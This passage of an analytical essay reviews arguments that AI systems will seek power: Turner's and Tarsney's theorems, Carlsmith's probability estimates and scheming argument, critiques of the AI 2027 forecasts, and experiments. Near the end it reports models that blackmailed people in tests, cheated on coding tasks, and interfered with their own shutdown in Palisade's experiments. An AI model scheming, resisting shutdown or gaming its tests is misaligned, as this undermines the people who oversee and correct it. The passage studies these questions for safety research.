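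Turner thought the paper had hedged its claims enough, and found the theorems helpful in almost every new environment he thought of. Another commenter said people often make the same complaint about theoretical economics and other fields that borrow a lot of mathematics, where the mathematics can mislead or intimidate readers. The commenter had no idea whether Ofer was right about the mathematics, but the comparison still fits how others use the result. A reader who can't check 19 definitions will probably remember the title, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, much as Pfleiderer's readers remember that "Q shows that X".

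### What does a trained system want?

Turner later found that the work makes a more basic mistake by treating reward as what a trained system wants. In training, reward only helps determine how strongly each update reinforces what the system just did. A robot that receives reward for putting away rubbish may learn to recognise rubbish, go to it and pick it up, without ever caring about the reward itself. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* quotes Turner's conclusion that "reward is not the trained agent's optimization target", and accepts it in a narrower form.

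If Turner is right, shuffling the rewards in a proof isn't the same as shuffling a trained system's goals. Turner came to regret spending thousands of hours on power-seeking theorems, and joked about being an expert on irrelevant counting arguments. But the retraction is only partial, because Turner still thinks we can learn something from the later paper with Tadepalli about systems that choose based on particular outcomes, such as how many diamonds they end up with.

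Turner's view of reward isn't settled either. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, taught successive versions of an OpenAI model that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers another, and found that later versions acted more in line with what the grader favoured. Training can therefore push a system towards doing what its grader favours, though it doesn't always.

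Turner also blames some of the confusion on suggestive names, including "reward", "agent", "optimal" and "power-seeking". One of Turner's posts quotes an old warning by the computer scientist Drew McDermott that programmers who name part of a program "understand" should call it G0034 instead, and see if they can still convince anyone that it understands something.

If we rename POWER "average best reward", the theorem becomes a claim that optimal policies tend to lead to states with a higher average best reward. That claim is just as true, but it no longer sounds like it is about control over people. Romer made a similar complaint about "location", but Turner and colleagues defined POWER precisely and wrote it in capitals to distinguish it from the ordinary word.

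### Does it help to count possible goals?

Thorstad's Dreamland example is an objection to the counting itself. It can be illustrated with the robot that can either switch off or settle in one of three rooms. If the robot is patient, three-quarters of permutations favour a room. Dreamland is a set of nine states in which the robot does nothing but count sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland replaces "off", nine of the twelve possible outcomes are in Dreamland, so three-quarters of permutations favour going there.

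This result implies that we could easily make AI safe by teaching it about Dreamland. A defender of the theorem would more likely reply that an intelligent robot would see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but making it means giving up the assumption that every permutation deserves equal weight, which the argument about shutdown also needs.

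The reply is surely correct, so the count depends on how finely the modeller divides the world into states. A defender could add that the futures open to a running AI system differ from one another far more than nine ways of counting sheep do. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what such a system would value, which the theorem does not cover.

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. If the robot gives "off" the highest value, it switches itself off, and the 18 permutations under which it would have stayed on have no effect on what it does. Those permutations matter only if slightly different training could easily have given the robot one of those other sets of values.

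Thorstad doubts that the values an agent assigns to its options could generally have been swapped easily. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and doesn't believe that a different upbringing could easily have swapped these numbers. Adding blackmail and murder to his options raises the share of permutations of his values that favour a crime from a half to three-quarters, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

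Training can produce results very different from what a count of the possible functions would suggest. In an example that Turner has quoted, researchers trained a neural network on 992 of the 100 million addition problems that pair two numbers from 0 to 9,999. Since there are 19,999 possible sums, a function picked at random from all those that fit the 992 would get only about one in 20,000 of the other problems right, but trained networks do generalise to problems they haven't seen. Training may still produce dangerous goals, but we can't learn how often by counting the possible goals. Krakovna and Kramar improved on simple counting by ruling out goals that don't fit the training, though they then gave equal weight to permutations of the remaining goals.

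Thorstad is less convincing when he suggests that training will work well enough. He asked the chatbot GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked if it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that the model understands what is wrong with the plan, but weak evidence about what an AI agent would do if it could carry the plan out.

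Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguished moral understanding from moral motivation. He complained that the theorems treat an agent as wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to grasp why it shouldn't. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a partial answer, since an agent can understand an objection without caring about it, but this possibility doesn't establish that such indifference is likely.

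The same paper criticises Benson-Tilsen and Soares for assuming nothing about how people would design their agent. Thorstad suggests that designers could give a large weight to the region where humans live, so that the agent would move resources into it. This would not be enough, because an agent in the Bit Universe that cares about a region fills it with 1s, whatever the people living there want. The designers would also have to get the agent's preferences about the region right, and whether they can do this is the main point in dispute.

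Thorstad also proposes multiplying an act's utility by the chance that people would judge it non-catastrophic, or by the square of that chance. Suppose a terrible act has a utility of 1,000 and a 1 per cent chance of being judged non-catastrophic, while an ordinary act has a utility of 5 and is certain to be judged so. Multiplying by the chance still ranks the terrible act higher, by 10 to 5. Multiplying by the square ranks it lower, by 0.1 to 5, but it would rank higher again if its utility were 100,000. His other suggestion, to ignore any act whose chance is too low, avoids this problem. All of these fixes assume that developers can make a system follow such a rule.

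### Which means would random goals favour?

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, called Sia, has desires, and that these would be random without careful design. Each complete way the world could turn out has a value independent of the others, and Sia maximises expected utility. In a single choice between two acts with different consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is seizing resources and the other is dancing.

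With three or more acts, Sia becomes more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. Suppose that two acts have certain outcomes and a third is a coin toss between two other outcomes. If the values follow a bell curve, she picks each certain act about 35 per cent of the time and the coin toss about 30 per cent. The expected utility of the coin toss is an average of two random values, so it is less often the highest of the three. (It is also less often the lowest.)

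Gallow also finds some support for Bostrom's claim that agents will protect their goals. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or change them so that she will choose a. Keeping them lets her pick the better of two outcomes, while changing them leaves her with only one. If all three values are independent draws from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two-thirds of the time. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even this claim, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

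For a similar reason, Sia favours acts that lead to more choices later. If she can take just one of ten prizes, offered one a day, she takes the first in only a tenth of cases.

Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that this isn't a bias towards survival. In each round, Sia can choose safety, which ends the game, or play and face a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. With up to ten rounds, there are eleven plans she could adopt, and she chooses safety in the first round in only one of them. If she were equally likely to adopt any plan, she would start by playing ten times in eleven. Her preference for leaving less to chance would make this somewhat less common, but the example still shows that an agent can favour having more choices while risking its life.

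It's also unclear whether Sia would want to get rid of humans. Humans might threaten her later choices, but other people also force us to make decisions, so a world without humans might leave her with fewer choices to make. Gallow adds that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". Someone who picks a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either.

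Gallow mostly lets Sia care about her own acts as well as what they achieve because, he argues, real agents can have such preferences. Even without this assumption, Sia would be equally likely to prefer either of two acts and, in the example above, more likely to keep her desires than to change them. But with the assumption, any of the available acts could be the one she chooses. If she cared only about outcomes and could bring about each of them for certain, she would never prefer a gamble among them to every act with a certain outcome. Developers mostly train systems to get results, so we might expect those systems to care more about results than about how they get them.

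### Tarsney's defence

Agents in Tarsney's model care only about final outcomes. At any point, an agent can choose from a set of lotteries over outcomes, and more power means, roughly, a larger set. Tarsney draws a random agent's utilities from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no utility function in advance. The only restriction is that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all the outcomes.

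When a random agent has to choose between two positions, a ranking of positions is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent is certain to. Tarsney proved results for four ways of saying that one position gives more power than another:

| The more powerful position offers | Strongest convergence |
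|---|---|
| Every lottery that the other offers, and more | Strict |
| The same, with room to improve on each of those lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| A copy of every lottery that the other offers, with the outcomes renamed, and more | Weak |
| A renamed copy, with room to improve in every direction | Strict |

Suppose a position gives equal chances of three outcomes, which an agent values at 1, 0.5 and 0, so the position's expected utility is 0.5. A second position offers the same chances but lets the agent move ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. Moving them from the worst outcome to the best raises expected utility to 0.6. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes would gain in this way, whichever it likes best. The agent in the example would accept a risk of nearly 17 per cent of the worst outcome to reach the second position.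 So the result covers what agents will pursue and some of what they will give up for it, as well as what would be useful to them.

Tarsney argues that survival usually increases power in this sense, because an agent that survives could always do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it. Free information can't shrink an agent's options, since the agent can ignore it. Gallow reached a different conclusion about survival, partly because Sia may care about which act she performs. If she does, no lottery open to her after one act is also open after another, so the first two rows of the table never apply to a choice between acts.

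Tarsney concedes that an agent with a strong enough aversion to power-seeking might turn power down. But if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it seems no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it.

The first two rows rarely apply exactly, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proved that no measure that ranks every pair of positions by power can always predict what a random agent is more likely to do. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving equal chances of the other nine. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 per cent, leaving the other nine at about 8 per cent each. An easily pleased agent values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, while a hard-to-please agent values one at 1 and nine at 0.

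| Expected utility | Rule out one outcome | Raise the chance of one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased agent | 1 | 0.92 |
| Agent that is hard to please | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easily pleased agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, and the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. A distribution over agents can treat all ten outcomes alike and still make nearly all agents easily pleased, or nearly all hard to please. Until we know which type is more common, we can't say which position a random agent would probably choose.

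This problem matters less for an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No expected utility maximiser could be in a better position, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Whether an agent would gamble for it depends on the alternative. If absolute power is worth 1 and failure 0, an agent that can have 0.9 without gambling should gamble only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent, while an agent that can have only 0.2 should gamble if its chance is above 20 per cent. Tarsney therefore thinks that convergence would be a better guide to the behaviour of an AI system with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than to that of one in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power is risky.

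### How much of Thorstad's criticism survives?

The Dreamland objection doesn't affect the first two rows of Tarsney's table. If a robot that stays on can still switch off or enter Dreamland later, it keeps every option that doing so now would give it. No set of values over final outcomes makes fewer options better, so there is no need to rename or count anything. The objection still applies to the last two rows, which treat a renamed outcome as equivalent to the original.

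Thorstad's objection that the theorems assume nothing about training has less force here too, because an agent devoted to human welfare would also prefer to have more options. But this means that an agent's wanting power in this sense doesn't show that it is dangerous. Thorstad notes that it might want power to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. His reply doesn't answer every worry about control, since even a well-meaning agent could be a problem if it resisted shutdown when its developers wanted to correct a mistake.

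The argument still doesn't show that seeking power leads to catastrophe. Tarsney says that power in this sense need not come at anyone else's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would give way to any of the others, each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents that want different things and won't give way do have to compete, but Tarsney leaves to future work the question of when an agent seeking power would try to take it from others.

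Tarsney also offers no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and accepts that they might turn out to be harmless. Tarsney remarks that even a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. That is true, but strict convergence gives a probability above 50 per cent only for an agent with random goals choosing between two suitably ranked positions. To estimate the probability for the first superintelligent agent, we would need to know how its training shapes its goals and what choices it will face.

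## Where do the probabilities in AI risk arguments come from?

Nobody yet knows how to measure what goals an advanced AI system will have, but people publish probabilities that such systems will cause a catastrophe. They get these numbers by counting possibilities, multiplying guessed probabilities for each step of an argument, or running a simulation. Economists have produced numbers in much the same ways for decades, and some think their profession states them far too confidently.

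### Incredible certitude

In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, the econometrician Charles Manski complained that studies of public policy often make certain predictions based on unsupported assumptions. In what he called conventional certitude, people accept a figure because a respected body produces it. America's Congressional Budget Office, for example, usually gives a single number for a bill's effect on the federal budget over ten years. In duelling certitudes, two studies make incompatible predictions from different assumptions, and neither reports any uncertainty. Manski also described researchers who choose assumptions to suit a conclusion they already favour (Pfleiderer's theoretical cherry-picking) and researchers who stretch a finding to people or conditions it never covered. In *The lure of incredible certitude*, Manski (2019) was not persuaded by the common excuse that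 policymakers want one answer and can't cope with a range.

A well-known case comes from climate economics, where governments have used models that combine the climate and the economy to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, concluded that these models tell us "very little."

One of his objections concerns the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. At 2 per cent a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $138 today, and at 4 per cent, about $20. A modeller can therefore change the answer sevenfold by choosing between two rates that both sound reasonable.

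He also objected to the damage function, the formula that turns warming into lost output. Suppose that warming of T degrees reduces output to 1/(1 + aT²) of what it would have been, and we choose a so that 2 degrees reduces output by 2 per cent. Six degrees then reduces it by about 15.5 per cent. If we use the fourth power of T instead of the square, and keep the 2 per cent loss at 2 degrees, six degrees reduces output by 62 per cent. We can't determine which formula to use from data on a world that has warmed only a little. A book review from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, quotes Pindyck's description of two popular damage functions as "just arbitrary functions".

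That is a little harsh. The Cato Institute, another think tank, explains that William Nordhaus and his colleagues built the damage function in their DICE model by adding up estimates for particular industries and regions. These estimates give the function some basis for modest warming, though much less for six degrees.

Modellers often give an unknown input a probability distribution and run the model thousands of times with different values. Pindyck (2017), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, argued that this "would buy us nothing". If we know that an input lies within certain limits, the runs do at least show how much the answer can vary. But if every run assumes that climate damage depends on the square of the temperature, the range of results doesn't account for the possibility that it depends on the fourth power.

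### Counting the ways to scheme

Counting possibilities can seem to give a probability when there are no data. The power-seeking theorems count permutations of rewards. Joseph Carlsmith made a looser counting argument in a 2023 report on scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. He argued that a very wide variety of goals could lead a system to scheme, because good behaviour in training would help it survive to pursue any of them. A system that behaves well without scheming needs a much more specific goal. Since we don't know which goals training favours, Carlsmith thought we should be fairly worried about getting a schemer. He called this a "hazy" counting argument and granted that it wasn't rigorous.

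Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the same reasoning wrongly implies that ordinary trained neural networks will fail on new problems. As in the addition example, this implication comes from counting the functions that fit the training data.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that we should count the programs that compute each function, not the functions themselves. Simple functions have more of these programs. Suppose every program is 20 bits long and the computer ignores any bits after the ones it needs. If a function needs 10 bits, the other 10 can take any value, so 1,024 programs compute it. Only 32 programs compute a function that needs 15 bits. Counting programs favours simple functions, which tend to do well on new examples, so it avoids the false prediction.

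A small example shows how much depends on this choice. In it, a system has behaved well throughout training and will later face three new situations, only one of which offers a chance to seize power. The system may have an honest goal, or it may have one of nine other goals, such as making stamps, that would lead it to behave well until that chance came.

| What we count | Honest | Scheming | Neither | Share that scheme |
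|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 1 | 9 | 0 | 90% |
| Patterns of good and bad behaviour in the new situations | 1 | 1 | 6 | 12.5% |
| Programs, if the honest goal needs 10 bits and each scheming goal 15 | 1,024 | 288 | 0 | 22% |
| Programs, if the honest goal needs 15 bits and each scheming goal 10 | 32 | 9,216 | 0 | 99.7% |

The nine scheming goals count as one pattern in the second row because they all produce the same behaviour. The other six patterns belong to systems that misbehave for no purpose. With 20 new situations there would be about a million patterns, and only one would be good in every situation. Belrose and Pope thought this kind of count absurd.

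The last two rows differ only in which goal takes less space to write down, and people disagree about that. "Make stamps" may be shorter than a full account of what the developers want. But a schemer also has to work out that behaving well now will help it reach its goal later, and Carlsmith thinks this extra reasoning matters more. Hubinger's way of counting is better than counting functions, but it doesn't give us a number, because nobody has measured either length in a real network.

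Carlsmith defended the hazy argument with the example of Bob, who eats out in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, Chinese seems a good bet. We then learn that Bob recently went golfing, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Carlsmith didn't think this should change our bet much. He argued that, similarly, one failed count doesn't make all counting worthless.

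Restaurants are easier to count than goals. A city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants because people there like Chinese food, so the number is evidence about their tastes. A count of possible goals isn't similar evidence about what training favours, and it depends on how finely we divide the goals, like the count in Thorstad's Dreamland example. Carlsmith accepted that direct evidence about what training favours would quickly outweigh any count. He also pointed out that Belrose and Pope had not discussed his report's other arguments for expecting schemers, which were based on how a system's goals might develop during training.

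### Multiplying six guesses

Carlsmith's best-known number comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises concern AI systems that make plans, understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion.

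| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
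| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The arithmetic is right, and Carlsmith sensibly rounded the result to about 5 per cent. He thought the true figure might be a percentage point or two higher, because AI could also take power in ways that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10 per cent. The note gives no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones changed.

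The probabilities are personal judgements. Carlsmith based his estimate for the first premise on forecasts of AI progress, found the third premise hard to think about, and said he hadn't thought very much about the sixth. He called his estimates unstable and didn't think he had worded the premises precisely enough for a prediction market.

Few people can tell whether their confidence in a claim is 40 or 50 per cent. If we lower all six of Carlsmith's probabilities by ten percentage points, the overall probability falls to 1.6 per cent, and if we raise them all by ten, with the last capped at 100, it rises to 12.7 per cent, nearly eight times the lower figure. Errors in different premises might cancel out, but someone who is generally too pessimistic will probably overestimate most of them. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise, the overall probability ranged from about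 1 to about 40 per cent.

A ten-point increase also changes the total more for some premises than for others. Raising the third premise from 40 to 50 per cent increases the total by a quarter, while raising the second from 80 to 90 per cent increases it by an eighth.

We can also update the probability of one premise without redoing the rest. AI has advanced so fast since 2021 that the first premise now looks close to certain. Setting it to 100 per cent and leaving the others alone gives an overall probability of 7.9 per cent. But the others may change too, because faster progress leaves less time to solve the problems that the later premises describe.

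### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked outsiders to review the argument and give their own probabilities. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects a dozen of the replies. Thorstad put the overall risk at 0.00002 per cent. Nate Soares, who had helped prove the theorem about harvesting a region for resources, put it above 77 per cent, nearly four million times higher. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares nevertheless called the report clear and well reasoned.

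Other estimates were much closer to Carlsmith's. Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he had estimated 3 per cent before looking at Carlsmith's numbers, and would now say 4. Tarsney got 3.5 per cent. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Tarsney | Superforecasters (median) |
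|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible to build | 65% | 55% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 40% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 40% |
| Total | 5% | 3.5% | 1% |

(The superforecasters' medians multiply to only 0.2 per cent. The median of a group's totals needn't equal the product of its medians.)

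Tarsney and Carlsmith nearly agree on the total but agree on only one of the six premises. The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42 per cent, against Carlsmith's 21, but gave the last three only 0.5 per cent, against his 25. They thought it more likely than he did that dangerous systems would be tempting to build, but also much more likely that people would contain the damage. Anyone who wants to change their minds should therefore discuss how well governments and companies respond to accidents, rather than whether such systems are possible. The best reason for writing the numbers down is that they show where people disagree, which we couldn't have learned from the totals or from a statement that the risk is "significant".

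The estimates still depend on how the question is worded. The superforecasters gave the first premise a probability of 80 per cent, but gave artificial general intelligence arriving by 2070 only 40 per cent. These are different milestones, and a reader who confuses them could halve or double the estimated risk.

### Does splitting an argument lower the answer?

Several critics thought that Carlsmith's method pushes the final estimate down, partly because people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A commenter on the *Reviews* noted that anyone can invent further conditions for a catastrophe, such as physics not destroying the universe first. Even if none of these conditions is worth worrying about, ten of them at a cautious 99 per cent each would cut the estimate by about a tenth.

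People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each of four steps towards catastrophe has a 90 per cent chance in a dangerous world and a 10 per cent chance in a safe one. Taken alone, each step has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying the four gives about 6 per cent. But if the first step happens, we are probably in the dangerous world, so the second should get 82 per cent, the third 89 and the fourth 90. The correct total is about 33 per cent. Carlsmith asked for the probability of each premise given the earlier ones, but a reviewer who thinks about each premise separately may give its probability taken alone without noticing.

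Ben Garfinkel, another reviewer, was surprised that his answers multiplied to 0.4 per cent, since he would have guessed a couple of per cent. He suspected that the number of steps had biased his estimate downwards, even if a catastrophe does require that many. His surprise is some evidence of the bias, but we can't tell from it which of his two numbers was better.

The bias can also run the other way. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger objected that a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe means 95 per cent confidence in avoiding one. If we instead list four things that must all go right for safety, and cautiously give each an 80 per cent chance, the chance of safety is only 41 per cent. People who avoid extreme numbers will therefore estimate a low risk if they list the steps to disaster and a high risk if they list the requirements for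 safety.

Carlsmith replied that refusing to split a claim is also risky, because it can hide how many things have to happen. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which multiply to 4.6 per cent. He admitted that this check was weak, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

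Some probabilities come from computer simulations, which can make them look less like guesses. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a month-by-month story of AI overtaking people in 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were later. They backed the story with a simulation to estimate when AI would be able to do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person.

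*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), by a pseudonymous computational physicist who read the code, concentrates first on the part that extends a trend in time horizons. A system has an 80 per cent time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The forecasters started with a horizon of 15 minutes and assumed it would first double in 4.5 months. They gave roughly 40 per cent of their probability to an exponential curve, in which every doubling takes equally long, and about as much to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last.

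The second curve has an odd consequence. The time needed for all the doublings, however many there are, is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, wherever it starts. Starting from 15 minutes, the curve reaches a horizon of ten working years in about 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, adds only about eight months. A Reddit user who tried 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation found that the most likely date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

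The 10 per cent matters much more than the starting point. If each doubling took 5 per cent less time than the last, the limit would be 90 months, and at 15 per cent it would be 30. The simulation varied other inputs from run to run but always used 10 per cent, so the spread of results left out one of the largest sources of doubt. This is a good example of Pindyck's worry about random sampling. The label "superexponential" was also vague, since it fits any curve that grows faster than an exponential one, and the write-up gave no equation for the curve it used.

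As titotal acknowledged, a curve that reaches an infinite horizon could still be a fair approximation for a few years, and the forecasters stopped using it once the horizon was long enough. But to use it as an approximation, they needed evidence for this particular curve. One of their arguments was that companies had begun to release new models sooner after training them. As titotal showed, this would make recent progress look faster than it was, which weakens the case for the curve.

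Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, checked the critique for errors before publication and agreed to drop that argument. His next version of the model also allowed for uncertainty about the 10 per cent. He still thought the model was the least bad one available, and he argued that publishing a flawed model lets other people criticise and improve it. titotal wanted strong evidence or a strong theoretical justification before anyone based decisions on a model. During the debate, a commenter cited Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake America's as a case where having no model would have been better than having a bad one. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, however, found titotal too strict in places about how closely a model must match past data.

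Both sides were partly right. Without the published code, titotal could not have found the fixed 10 per cent. But most people who saw the forecast never read the code, and the graphs mainly made the forecast look more reliable to them.

### What happened to the forecasts

The forecasters have since checked their predictions against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as in their story, and later raised this to about 75. By April 2026 they were moving their forecasts earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would value above all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him so much that he cut the time horizon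 he thought such an AI would need from three years to one. That change may have been sensible, but it was a judgement that he could not have derived from any measurement of time horizons.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". They said it was unclear what horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be, and that people strongly disagreed about whether growth would be superexponential. In saying so, they conceded much of titotal's case. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

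Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts sharply in November. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. They now all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

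The update is more open about its uncertainty than the original forecast was. It compares several methods, whose dates for the first milestone run from February 2027 to mid-2028. It also says that there may be mistakes in the modelling, but that these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions. But the methods are not independent, because several rely on evidence about the pace of work at Anthropic. The February date also assumes the 1.7 is correct, although METR said that it wouldn't be surprised by an overall speed-up of anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

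Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Because they had published that number, they could see that the model had probably gone wrong. They looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. The February 2027 date comes from the same model, restricted to the runs that match METR's estimate.

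## What have experiments added to the formal arguments?

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained by anything like today's methods will end up with alien preferences, and will destroy humanity once they are powerful enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that this argument, the best-known case for expecting AI to kill everyone, makes no predictions that anyone can check, unlike the AI 2027 forecasts.

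### Is the case for doom unfalsifiable?

Barnett and colleagues agree that it is unreasonable to demand evidence from a hostile superintelligence, but they want a theory of training that also makes predictions about current systems. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to a chatbot's friendliness, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning could make us suspect a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office, because poisoners also share food.

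Barnett and colleagues go too far in calling Yudkowsky and Soares's theory unfalsifiable, as their own essay shows. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases such as models that blackmailed people in tests or cheated on coding tasks as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are human faults, so the cases support the opposite theory. If evidence can favour one theory over the other, both can be tested. A fairer complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is too vague for anyone to say in advance which observations would count against it.

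One reader replied that a logical argument doesn't need data, and that dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The first point is true of the step from premises to conclusion, but the second is itself an empirical premise. Another reader said that preferences needn't be alien to be dangerous, because one selfish human with superhuman intelligence could also cause a disaster. That seems right, and it makes it less reassuring that the faults look human.

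Good behaviour is some evidence that a system is safe, but its strength depends on how often a dangerous system would behave well too. Suppose a safe system passes a test 99 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 90 per cent. Ten independent passes then cut the odds that a system is dangerous by about 60 per cent. If a dangerous system would pass as often as a safe one, because it is waiting for a better opportunity, no number of passes changes the odds. Today's harmless behaviour can therefore neither refute nor support a theory about patient, capable schemers.

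Yudkowsky (September 2026) wrote in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)* that an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face fitted what he had already noticed in recent models, that the part that talks to users, and seems eager to obey them, didn't appear to control the part that writes code. He compared the talking part to the German ambassador who sincerely reassured Moscow in 1941 while Berlin prepared to invade. Barnett and colleagues object to explanations published after the event, as this one was. But people can test this one, because it implies that a model's statements about what it intends should be a poor guide to what it does.

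Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related criticism in January 2026. He wrote that pessimists had mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof, and that the argument relied on a hidden assumption that an AI system pursues a single narrow goal. Some critics answered that the usefulness of power is a fact about the world, which we can see in markets and computer security, and that a system that never sought power would be too weak to do what people want from it. Amodei's defenders gave the example of a programming assistant that might understand that taking over the world would help it finish a program, but still just write the program because training shaped it to do that. This is Thorstad's distinction between useful means and pursued means, and whether a system pursues a useful means depends on its training.

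All of these people have something at stake. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and Amodei's company sells AI models. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell and have given such warnings for many years. We can assess their arguments without determining their motives, as we can with Romer and his opponents.

### Do models resist being shut down?

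Turner and colleagues' shutdown theorem is about the share of possible goals that would lead a system to avoid shutdown. To test it directly, researchers would train many copies of a system on shuffled rewards and count how many avoid shutdown. In the best-known shutdown experiments, researchers instead put an already trained model in one situation and record what it does.

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. When the instructions asked the model to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 interfered with it in 7 of 100 runs. Without that request, o3 interfered in 79.

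Senthooran Rajamanoharan and a colleague at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, because the model was asked both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they added a statement that allowing the shutdown took priority. The interference disappeared in o3, the smaller o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

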